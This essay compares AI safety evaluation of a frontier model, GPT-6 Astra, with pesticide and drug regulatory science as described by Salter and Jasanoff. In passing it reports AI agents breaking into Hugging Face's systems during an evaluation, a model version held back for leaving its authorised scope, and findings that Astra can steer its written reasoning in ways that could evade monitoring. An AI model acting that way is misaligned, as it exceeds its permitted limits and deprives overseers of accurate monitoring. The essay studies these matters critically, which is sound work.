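# AI safety evaluation as regulatory science: what Salter's and Jasanoff's accounts imply for its standards of evidence

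## AI safety evaluations and the decisions they serve

AI safety evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems for abilities and behaviours that could lead to serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a few companies build. Testers try to find out whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, speed up AI research, or act outside the limits its operators set. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, what protections it needs and, sometimes, whether to continue training it.

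Governments have been making decisions of this kind about pesticides and medicines for much longer, and much testing exists mainly to inform those decisions. Liora Salter (1988) and Sheila Jasanoff (1990) described this science made for regulators, which has its own deadlines and standards of evidence. AI testing developed mostly outside government, and nobody has settled which standards it should meet.

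### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in safety work it mostly tests whether the model can do something dangerous. One example is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.78%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with it.

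Elicitation is the effort testers spend to bring out a model's best performance, through better prompts, software tools or extra training. It matters because a model gets no credit for questions it declines to answer, even if it knows the answers. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI had set 80% as the level that would cause concern, so whether the score reached that level depended on how the testers treated refusals.

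A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, and describes them in words. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

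No single test measures whether a model fits a description like that, so OpenAI also picks "indicative thresholds", scores it treats as a sign that a model may have reached the level. For the High level in biology, it uses four tests and sets most of the thresholds at about the 80th percentile of human experts.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
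|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors planted in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors planted in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four on raw scores, but OpenAI concluded that it had passed three and treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

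A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties thresholds and evaluations to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose first version dates from December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

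A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For instance, a developer might claim that no customer can use its model to shut down a power grid. It would support that claim with smaller ones: the model refuses such requests, monitoring software catches people who get round the refusals, and only vetted customers can reach the less restricted version. Each smaller claim would need its own test results, and a sceptical reader could challenge any of them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had newly introduced.

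### How a pesticide gets to market

A company that wants to sell a new weedkiller for food crops in the United States needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes in advance the studies it expects for each type of use. The company must find out how poisonous the chemical is in a single dose, whether years of small doses cause cancer in rats and mice, and whether it harms pregnant animals or their young. It must also measure how much stays on the harvested crop, how long the chemical lasts in soil and water, and what it does to fish, birds and bees. The company pays for this work, which takes years, and either does it in-house or hires contract laboratories. Rules on record-keeping and audits cover the laboratories.

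The company then submits the full study reports to the agency, along with its proposed label. EPA scientists review the studies and may reject a badly run one and ask for it to be repeated. They work out a dose that they consider safe for people, usually by dividing the highest dose that did no harm in animals by a safety factor of 100 or more. They then compare that dose with the amount that farm workers and people who eat the food are likely to take in. On difficult questions, the agency can call in a panel of outside scientists.

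The EPA can refuse the application or grant it with conditions. The label sets the crops, the maximum dose and the protective clothing, and a farmer who ignores it breaks federal law. The agency can register a product while some studies are still outstanding. It reviews each registration at least every fifteen years and can cancel one. A new medicine takes a similar route through the Food and Drug Administration, with trials in human patients as the central evidence.

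The agency chooses the questions, reviews the answers and makes the decision. But the manufacturer produces nearly all the data, which has long caused problems.

### How GPT-6 Astra got to market

Astra's assessment came at an awkward time, after a break-in that did not involve it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations.

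OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had been evaluating the model for a few days and had reached this conclusion the night before. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI acted on it immediately. It tightened security around the model, extended automatic monitoring to all work in which Astra acts as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests. It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

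This was less than OpenAI's 2025 framework seems to call for. In it, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI had not yet declared Astra Critical, and it could argue that the new controls were the missing standard. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether it applied and judged its own compliance.

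In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was under way. On the same day, OpenAI still described the evidence on Astra as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later it reached a firm view, applying the threshold in its 2025 wording.

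On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. The evidence was of uneven quality. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, into working attacks. OpenAI doubted the score because Astra's training data might have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

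The most important evidence came from trials against real products. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took 12 more hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

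Irregular, a private security laboratory that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, a strict reader could have concluded that two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory did not meet it. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, which placed more obligations on it.

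OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions. By default, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack program that shows a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, an access tier for verified security professionals, it completed 92%. OpenAI planned to open that tier only after a small group of testers had used the advanced functions. The conditions of use work a little like a pesticide label, but a farmer who departs from the label is breaking the law, while a customer who departs from OpenAI's conditions may be blocked by its software or lose the account. OpenAI can also change its conditions at any time.

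OpenAI's internal procedure resembles a regulatory agency's. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes a summary, withholding details that could help attackers, and it kept editing that summary after the release. On 9 September it added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

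In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement, according to the company's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

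### Who runs the tests and what hangs on them

Developers carry out most evaluations of their own models, partly because only they have full access before release. Private evaluators also run tests. For Astra, Irregular tested attacks, SecureBio tested biological knowledge, and four other organisations looked for ways round the safeguards. Governments run tests too, most prominently through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute examined how far Astra can control its written reasoning, which matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, so it made no claim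 about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

None of these outsiders could have stopped the release. OpenAI's framework commits it to independent testing when it judges that a model warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible". Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to document parts of their safety work, but they create nothing like the EPA's registration system.

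The results still affect which safeguards OpenAI applies and how much testing it does. Astra stayed below the indicative scores on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biology, so it kept the High safeguards and did not need stronger ones. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High biology test, so OpenAI saw no need to run the Critical tests on it.

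### Research, evidence for a decision, or both

Readers can judge an evaluation's results as research, asking whether the evaluation measures what it claims to measure, whether others could repeat it, and whether the conclusion follows. They can also judge the results as evidence for a decision, asking whether the evidence is good enough to act on by the time the decision is due.

One of Astra's biology tests shows the difference. The model is given laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein called SHP2 and must predict the rest. OpenAI set the indicative score for Critical at 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called the choice difficult and preliminary. Astra scored 0.40. A referee for a scientific journal would want to know how a score of 0.60 on a harmless protein relates to the ability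 to design a dangerous virus, and might well reject the paper. OpenAI could not wait for a better answer if it wanted to release Astra on 3 September, and a rough threshold set with expert advice is easier to defend than none.

Evidence for decisions cannot always be weaker than evidence for research, though, because some errors do more harm than others. The perfect ExploitBench score was also poor research evidence, since the model had probably seen some of the answers. Using it as a reason for caution did little harm, because the likely error was to make Astra look more dangerous than it was, which meant some delay and some unnecessary safeguards. If the SHP2 threshold is too high, a model that needs Critical safeguards would be released without them. A referee would mark down both tests for much the same reason, that the score may not mean what it appears to mean. Someone deciding on a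 release has reason to be far stricter about the SHP2 test, but OpenAI does not publish a rule for how much stricter.

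## Salter's and Jasanoff's accounts of science made for regulators

When OpenAI chose 0.60 as its warning score on the SHP2 test, it had to set a number before anyone knew the right one. Scientists who advise governments on chemicals and drugs routinely do the same, and in the late 1980s two scholars examined how they do it. Liora Salter, of the communication department at Simon Fraser University in Canada, studied the committees that set limits on chemical exposure. Sheila Jasanoff, a lawyer who became a professor of science policy at Cornell University, studied American federal agencies, chiefly the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

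### The captan panel

Salter had sat on such a committee herself. In 1977 news came out that a testing laboratory had falsified data behind a large number of pesticide registrations, and Canada and several other countries began to re-examine the chemicals. Two Canadian government departments disagreed about captan, which farmers use widely on apples, cherries and berries, and in 1981 the government appointed a panel of experts, including Salter, to advise on it.

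Animal studies of the pesticide captan gave cause for concern, but nobody could show that it was dangerous to people in the amounts they were likely to eat. In the preface to her 1988 book *Mandated Science*, Salter says that people should at the very least have washed their fruit. Captan comes off apples fairly easily but is harder to remove from berries, and for a long time she did not eat strawberries. She left the panel no more confident about captan, or about how governments had reached their decisions on many other pesticides.

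Toxicologists could not have derived the advice "wash your fruit" from their animal studies alone, because it also depends on how much trouble washing is, how much people like strawberries and how cautious they want to be.

Salter called this kind of work mandated science, a phrase she credited to Andrew Thompson, then director of the Westwater Institute at the University of British Columbia. She defined it as science produced or interpreted "for the purposes of public policy", as quoted in Brigitte Nerlich's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*, a post on the Making Science Public blog.

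The word "interpret" makes the definition much broader. Darrin Belousek, who applied Salter's idea in a 2004 article, distinguished two forms of mandated science. Officials may commission new studies, or they may ask a person or committee to review existing academic research. A university study of lead in children's blood becomes mandated science of the second kind once a committee uses it to argue for a limit, even if the researchers never thought about regulation.

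### Four cases of standard-setting

Salter's *Mandated Science* (1988), written with the assistance of Edwin Levy and William Leiss, centres on four case studies. Two concern organisations that set standards, and two concern public controversies over a chemical. In *Standards Revisited*, the chapter that compares them, Salter (1988) says that each illustrates a different aspect of the work.

The first organisation the researchers came across was the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which few people had heard of. They found it by asking where Canada's standards came from. Canada had originated only a few, because neither the federal nor the provincial authorities could afford to develop a full range. According to Levy's *In the Eye of the Storm* (1988), regulators usually adopted standards from elsewhere. Sometimes they issued no regulation and relied on the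 existence of an outside standard. Outside standards also helped to settle workers' compensation awards. Levy thought this was typical of all countries. The researchers traced most of the standards Canada used to the ACGIH.

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private professional association. One of its committees publishes "threshold limit values" for several hundred substances. Each value is a concentration in workplace air that the committee believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The ACGIH offers the values as guidelines for trained hygienists, not as a sharp line between safe and dangerous concentrations. Governments made many of them law anyway. The United States adopted about 400 in the early 1970s, when its new workplace safety agency needed limits quickly.

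Castleman and Ziem (1988), two independent consultants in occupational health, concluded that most of the values had poor scientific support. West Germany had adopted the ACGIH list in 1955, and when its authorities later reviewed the documentation for their own limits, they judged that fewer than 10% had sufficient evidence. RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, a campaigning newsletter, reported that the committee members responsible for a chemical often worked for the company that made it. One Dow Chemical representative took charge of the limits for at least 30 of Dow's products. At least 104 limits were based wholly or partly on unpublished company communications that outsiders could not obtain.

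The newsletter was not neutral, and it made sense to involve Dow's staff, since the manufacturer often knew most about how a chemical affected the people who handled it. But other scientists could not check a limit that rested on a private letter, and governments that copied the list had not checked its limits either. A committee's best guesses, meant as advice, became law without anyone looking at the evidence again. Lawmakers who are short of staff could likewise write into law the thresholds that AI developers now set for themselves, without checking the evidence behind them.

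The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards sponsored by two United Nations agencies, has a more formal procedure. For pesticide residues, a meeting of scientists reviews data on each chemical's toxicity and on how much of it stays on the crop, then recommends a limit. Government delegations then debate the recommendation in the Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, which is Salter's second case.

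Scientists set the limit by starting from the residue that remains when a farmer uses the pesticide as the approved directions require. They then check that people who eat such food would stay within a safe daily intake. An apple above the limit may therefore have been sprayed too much or too late, but it may still be harmless to eat. Few shoppers know this. A standard can reassure people even when they are wrong about what it measures. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, many people took comfort from hearing that their drinking water met the international standard for radiation, and they thought of the bodies that set such standards as unbiased and scientific.

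The other two cases began with people who already objected to a chemical. Toronto's controversy was over lead from smelters near people's homes. Salter traces it through a court case, a stage she calls "Words Become Dangerous", a round of studies, and finally a hearing that, in her phrase, "acts as a court". In her account, the lawyers arrive before the main studies. Lawyers can also ask the people who chose a number questions that a committee of specialists rarely has to answer, such as whose children they had in mind.

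Hardware shops sold the wood preservative pentachlorophenol for protecting decks, with a warning on the can. Levy (1988), in *An Economic Poison*, reports that nobody seriously questioned whether it was dangerous. A Canadian labour union wanted a ban, especially on industrial uses, and Sweden and Japan already had one. Some government officials expected the union to win, even though they believed people could use the chemical safely. They thought a ban would show only that pentachlorophenol had become a "political chemical".

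The evidence in this dispute was of many kinds, and no single discipline trains people to weigh all of it together. Levy cites Swedish studies of whether people with soft-tissue cancers had worked with chlorophenols, the chemical family that includes pentachlorophenol, or with related weedkillers. He also cites studies of sawmill workers, Canadian government reports on dioxins, a letter from the union's president and an Australian royal commission on chemicals used in Vietnam.

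The officials who called the chemical political implied that their own position was not, but that position included two claims that toxicology had not settled. "People can use it safely" is a prediction that sawmill workers and householders will follow instructions, and "so there is no need for a ban" is a judgement about how much risk those people should run if they do not.

In comparing her cases, Salter cites a theory of legal procedure by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker. They argued that a neutral investigator is best suited to disputes about what is true, but that in disputes between competing interests, the parties need control over how they present their own side. This division is hard to apply to standards, because setting them usually involves both kinds of dispute, often within the same question.

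### The idealised picture of science

Governments turn to scientists in these disputes because they hope science can be impartial. Belousek, quoted in Making Science Public, says that mandated science in general relies on an ideal image of science as objective knowledge, and that officials who have to choose between private interests assume science can be a neutral arbiter, or at least an honest broker.

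People who do regulatory science know how far it is from the ideal of pure science. They must recommend something by a deadline, often using evidence gathered for another purpose. Yet the authority of their recommendation comes from that ideal, so they have a reason to present it as more purely scientific than it is. An opponent who finds a value judgement in it can then call the science corrupt, although the judgement may have been unavoidable and even sensible.

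One scientist whom Salter interviewed described the work done for regulators as "not science, but 'screening'". A laboratory that screens chemicals runs the same tests on each one to find those that need attention, and it does not have to explain how a chemical causes harm. This is a fair description of much routine toxicology and of many capability evaluations. An evaluation may show that a model answers virology questions well, for example, without showing how it does so or what a malicious person could achieve with the answers. Screening is useful as long as nobody treats a passing result as proof of safety.

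But the word does not cover what the captan panel did, or what expert committees do for drug regulators. In 2001 Levy described one such committee, which advised the FDA on skin and eye drugs, as a model case of mandated science. The FDA asks each member to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective, a broader question than any member's field can answer. A toxicologist can say what dose harms animals, and a pharmacologist can say how fast the body clears the drug. Levy called the overall finding "meta-disciplinary" because no discipline has a method for combining those results with everything else the committee has heard.

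The committee combines its members' judgments by voting. A vote is crude, but it lets anyone see that some members thought the evidence sufficient and others did not. Levy contrasted this with cases in which the combining happens implicitly. When OpenAI combined four biology scores into a single classification of Astra, outsiders saw the scores and the classification but no vote.

### Jasanoff's table

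Jasanoff's account begins with a change in what American officials had to know. President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 to reduce pollution, which the White House thought of as observable harm. Over the next few years, Congress also required the agency to prevent harm that had not happened yet, as Jasanoff (1992) recounts in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*. The country had waited for workers to fall ill from asbestos before acting, and the politics of the 1970s ruled out waiting again. The EPA therefore had to predict cancers, often with new and disputed methods.

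Regulating pollutants raised questions that nobody had needed to answer before, such as how much ozone a person takes in while exercising, or how much formaldehyde a rat in a test chamber actually breathes. Researchers ordinarily argue about such questions until most of them settle on a method, but the EPA often had to choose a method before they had agreed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency at its founding and again in the 1980s, said that it could no longer tell people they were "home free", because it was dealing with hundreds of pollutants for which science could not determine a safe level.

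Jasanoff at first called science made for regulators "policy-relevant science". In her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*, she called it regulatory science and included a table contrasting it with the research science of universities. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, gives the comparison as follows.

| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | "Truths" relevant to policy | Original and significant "truths" |
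| Institutions | Government and industry | Universities |
| Products | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Incentives | Meeting legal requirements | Professional recognition and advancement |
| Time-frame | Statutory timetables, political pressure | Open-ended |
| Options | Accept or reject the evidence | Accept it, reject it or wait for more data |
| Accountable to | Congress, courts, media | Professional peers |
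| Procedures | Audits and site visits, regulatory peer review, judicial review, legislative oversight | Formal and informal peer review |
| Standards | No fraud; approved protocols and agency guidelines; legal tests of sufficiency | No fraud; methods that peers accept; statistical significance |

Goals come first because they determine which studies are worth doing. Few journals want a paper reporting that a familiar weedkiller caused no tumours in rats, but the EPA cannot register the weedkiller without that result. Jasanoff puts "truths" in quotation marks in both columns because she thinks that scientists everywhere partly negotiate what counts as true.

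The rows on institutions and products reflect who needs the work. A manufacturer's study report goes to the agency and may never appear in a journal, so scientists outside the agency and the company may not know it exists. The ACGIH had the same problem with unpublished company data, but an agency's own scientists can at least demand the full report.

A university scientist gets little credit for running a standard test on an uninteresting chemical, so researchers leave many of these tests undone. A legal requirement gets them done, but it gives a company no reason to look beyond the required studies, and some reason not to, since further studies might reveal a problem.

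A researcher can put a question aside for ten years, while an agency faces a statutory deadline or pressure from a minister or senator. The row on options affects standards of evidence most. A researcher with weak evidence can respectably decline to conclude anything, but Jasanoff gives the regulator only two choices, to accept the evidence or reject it.

That is too strict if taken literally, since the EPA does sometimes wait for a repeated or missing study. But waiting always favours somebody. If a pesticide is already on farms, delay suits the manufacturer and leaves people exposed. If it is new, delay costs the manufacturer sales and keeps a possibly useful product from farmers. Jasanoff similarly says that sceptics can nearly always ask for more research, and that a decision to go ahead gives up further data in order to act sooner. AI developers face the same choice, but a company testing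 its own unreleased model both pays for the delay and decides how long it lasts.

The two rows on accountability cover who can find fault, and how. A researcher's critics are other specialists, who referee the paper, try to build on it, or ignore it. A regulator's critics include members of Congress, judges and journalists. They cannot repeat the experiment, so they rely on other checks. Auditors visit the laboratory and compare its records with its report, which they can do without knowing whether the experiment was worth doing. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning.

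The last row covers standards, where the two columns share only a ban on fraud and misrepresentation. A university biologist must use methods that other biologists accept and normally needs a statistically significant result, by convention one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. A company's laboratory must follow an approved protocol, and its results must support a finding that meets a legal test such as "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not.

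A study can therefore be good by one set of standards and poor by the other. An inventive experiment may impress biologists but carry little weight in a registration because it followed no approved protocol. Evidence too weak for a scientific paper may also be strong enough for a regulation. In a 1976 case about the EPA's power to regulate lead additives in petrol, a federal appeals court held that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties", and that the EPA could act on imperfect knowledge to prevent harm.

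Jasanoff also argues that regulatory science is harder to judge than university research. Laboratories in an established field mostly agree about methods and quality. Regulatory studies often cross several fields and have little time, and so much money and health depend on the result that every interested party looks for the reading that suits it. Molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may also honestly disagree about what makes an experiment adequately controlled. Some toxicologists insist on comparing dosed animals only with undosed animals in the same experiment, while others also use records of undosed animals from earlier experiments. Scientists also differ in whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger, and that preference can affect how they read an ambiguous result.

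### Serviceable truth

Jasanoff's standard for agencies that must act on disputed evidence is serviceable truth. In *The Fifth Branch* she requires such knowledge to be scientifically acceptable, to support a reasoned decision, and to assure the people exposed to the risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests in pursuit of a certainty that science cannot supply. In a 2011 interview she described it as science that is "good enough for decisions" and said that scientists and policymakers share the responsibility for producing it.

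The third condition is easy to overlook, but without it serviceable truth could mean whatever evidence was available when the decision was made. An agency that demanded conclusive proof of harm before protecting anyone would fail to meet it, however rigorous its science. An AI developer's threshold can meet the first two conditions if competent experts help to set it. The third is harder for a private company to meet, because the people who would bear the risk have no formal way to challenge the company's choice.

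Jasanoff is interested in how an agency persuades people that its evidence is adequate, more than in how much evidence is enough. She does not answer the second question, and probably nobody could in general. She compares findings in research science with findings in regulatory science. A research finding gains standing as other scientists use it. If it is wrong, some of the work that depends on it will go wrong too, and somebody may notice. A regulatory finding, such as "this pesticide causes cancer", leads to a ban or a warning label. Jasanoff says scientists do not go on to test it, so its standing depends entirely on how the agency produced it.

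That is too strong as a general rule. The manufacturer of a restricted chemical has good reason to pay for further tests, and university toxicologists may also take an interest. But the EPA did behave as though the credibility of its conclusions depended on its procedures. During the 1970s it moved from only stating that a substance caused cancer to explaining, in growing detail, how it had reached that conclusion.

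In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency used seven "cancer principles" to justify cancelling the registration of the insecticide DDT. By 1975, when it turned to two other insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, there were seventeen. In 1985 the White House science office listed thirty-one for federal agencies in general. Much of this growth came from lawsuits by pesticide manufacturers, since each case forced the agency to spell out another assumption.

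The effort did not end the arguments, because every assumption the EPA wrote down gave its opponents something specific to attack. Its 1986 guidelines named a default mathematical model for estimating the risk at low doses from the tumours that animals developed at high ones, but let the EPA use a different model when it judged that evidence on a particular chemical justified the change. Chemical companies complained that the agency clung to outdated assumptions, and others accused it of publishing estimates that looked more precise than they were. Jasanoff observes that by the mid-1980s the scientific positions on cancer risk had come to look remarkably like the political positions on the environment.

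An agency could wrongly conclude from this that it should publish less. Opponents would then have fewer details to dispute, but it would also be harder for anyone to find out whether the agency had made a mistake. The EPA also responded by consulting outside scientists more often and more seriously, so that it did not have to vouch for its own reasoning.

### Drawing the line between science and policy

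Once outside scientists are involved, someone has to decide which questions they should answer. Scholars call drawing such lines boundary work, a term the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983 for the ways scientists mark off science from other activities and so protect its authority. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, found boundary work in disputes over cancer-causing chemicals, where scientists, officials and interest groups each used language that separated science from policy to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

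Jasanoff examined three sets of terms. "Trans-science", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's name for questions that scientists can ask but cannot answer through science, and "science policy" both refer to areas where scientists cannot claim final authority. "Risk assessment" and "risk management" separate estimating a danger from deciding what to do about it. "Peer review" assigns a question to experts, which raises the issue of who counts as a peer.

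The labels "risk assessment" and "risk management" can determine who sets the safety factor of 100 that the EPA commonly applies to animal results. By convention, this combines a factor of ten for people being more sensitive than animals with another ten for some people being more sensitive than others. Toxicologists know something about both differences, but the choice between 50, 100 and 1,000 also depends on how cautious the agency wants to be. If that choice is risk assessment, scientists should make it without politicians' involvement, but if it is risk management, an official should make it and answer for it. A manufacturer or an environmental group can be expected to favour whichever label gives the decision to the side more sympathetic to it.

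Agencies did this as well. In the late 1970s the EPA argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" in its ozone standard was a policy matter, so that it could decide this without review by its science advisers, who had criticised the standard.

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity raises a similar question, because someone had to decide whether Astra's two break-ins indicated that it could break into "many" systems. Security experts can say how alike well-protected systems are and whether the method would work on others, but they cannot say how many successful break-ins ought to trigger the strictest safeguards. OpenAI did not have to argue over whether the question belonged to the experts or the decision-makers, because it employed the experts and made the decision itself.

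In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary of her own work, Jasanoff says that people create the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving advice. But in the 1993 article she recommends keeping the roles of scientists and officials institutionally separate, partly for symbolic reasons, since the public needs some assurance that the evidence meets scientific standards. She thinks it is hopeless to try to sort every question in a dispute into pure fact or pure value before anyone may discuss it.

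### How the two accounts compare

In the 2011 interview Jasanoff defined regulatory science as the body of scientific and technical knowledge that serves regulatory decision-making, a definition Salter could have accepted with small changes. Both distinguish regulatory science by its purpose, so the same rat study could be research science in one setting and regulatory science in another.

Salter and Jasanoff studied different governments, though. American regulators in this period tended to publish their reasoning, argue about the science in public and defend it in court. For several suspected carcinogens, including formaldehyde, the EPA estimated the risk with mathematical models, while Canada's health department used the older method of dividing a dose by a safety factor. Canadian officials also made more of their decisions in private. The accountability rows in Jasanoff's table, with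 Congress and the courts at the top, describe the American arrangement. Salter's book has much more on committees that belong to no government and on countries that adopt standards set elsewhere.

Salter and Jasanoff also use the idealised picture of science differently. Salter examines what happens when people expect mandated science to match it. Jasanoff doubts that research science matches it either. In her view, university scientists also settle disputes through negotiation and compromise, but they do so among themselves, with more time and less involvement from lawyers.

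Salter's cases are currently the closer match for AI evaluation. A frontier developer that writes its own thresholds resembles the ACGIH more than the EPA, because it has expertise and influence but no legal duty to justify them. Jasanoff's table is more useful for seeing what would change if a regulator with real powers set the thresholds instead.

### The agencies' own meaning of "regulatory science"

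People who work in drug regulation often use "regulatory science" differently, to mean the development of better tools, standards and methods for assessing products. The FDA's 2011 strategic plan, *Advancing Regulatory Science at FDA*, covered this kind of improvement. A common definition, which Making Science Public quotes, describes it as applying the scientific method to improve how companies develop new drugs and devices and how officials review and oversee them.

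When a company feeds a pesticide to rats for two years and sends the EPA the results, that is regulatory science in Jasanoff's sense. Officials would also use the term for a government laboratory's work on a cell test that could replace the rats, and the laboratory might well publish that work in a journal like any other research. In AI, the scores in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* are closer to the rat study, and research on how to stop refusals from distorting scores is closer to the cell test.

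Several people used the term "regulatory science" in the 1980s. A. Alan Moghissi founded an Institute for Regulatory Science in Virginia in 1985, and Mark Rushefsky used the term in his 1986 book *Making Cancer Policy*. In Japan, Mitsuru Uchiyama wrote about regulatory science in 1987, and later defined it as the science of optimising scientific and technological developments for the sake of human health. Jasanoff's version came in 1990 and became the usual one in science and technology studies, the study of how scientists and engineers work and how their work affects society.

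Agencies mostly use "regulatory science" as a term of approval, and someone who says that a country needs more of it wants better tests and faster reviews. Jasanoff uses the term descriptively, for science that may be good or bad. The two uses can cause misunderstanding, because an official who has spent a career improving tests may hear Jasanoff's remarks on negotiation and politics as an accusation.

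### Objections

Jasanoff raised the most obvious objection herself in a footnote to the 1993 article. She says that regulatory science and research science are ideal types, simplified models that bring out a contrast, and that real science seldom fits neatly into either. University scientists take government contracts, company scientists publish papers, and an academic study can become the main evidence in a regulatory dispute. So comparing AI evaluation with the table one row at a time is more useful than classifying it by how many rows match the left-hand column. A test might have a regulator's deadline, a university's methods and no outside accountability, and each of those facts separately affects how far to trust the result.

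Another difficulty is that the left-hand column describes one country. Alan Irwin and others built on Jasanoff's account in 1997, and Rothstein, Irwin and colleagues then examined pesticide regulation in the United Kingdom in *Regulatory science, europeanization, and the control of agrochemicals* (1999). European governments were supposed to be working within a harmonised framework of shared rules and tests. The researchers found that regulatory cultures continued to diverge under this framework, and that British practice still depended heavily on national institutions, local judgements about who was an expert, and long-standing relationships of trust.

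A standard protocol is meant to let an official in one country rely on a report from a laboratory in another, provided the laboratory followed the approved steps. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that officials also rely on knowing the people involved, and that this familiarity does not carry over between countries. Shared AI evaluations might run into the same difficulty, with two governments accepting the same scores but disagreeing about whether to believe the company that produced them.

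The sharpest objection is to the philosophy behind Jasanoff's account. She works in the constructivist tradition, which holds that social influences, as well as nature, help to shape scientific claims. In the 2011 interview she said that no science is free of bias, because choosing one experiment over another already commits a scientist to a path. This is true in a sense, but it stretches the word "bias". An account of regulatory science needs a way to distinguish a researcher who studies lead because she cares about children from the laboratory that made up its pesticide data.

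John Abraham, a sociologist who has studied the regulation of medicines, accepts that social and political factors heavily influence regulatory science but denies that it is therefore "simply politics by another name". On a realist view like his, a drug either damages patients' livers or it does not, whatever a committee has agreed. Outsiders can then argue not only that a committee followed bad procedure, but also that it gave a company the benefit of the doubt and got the answer wrong.

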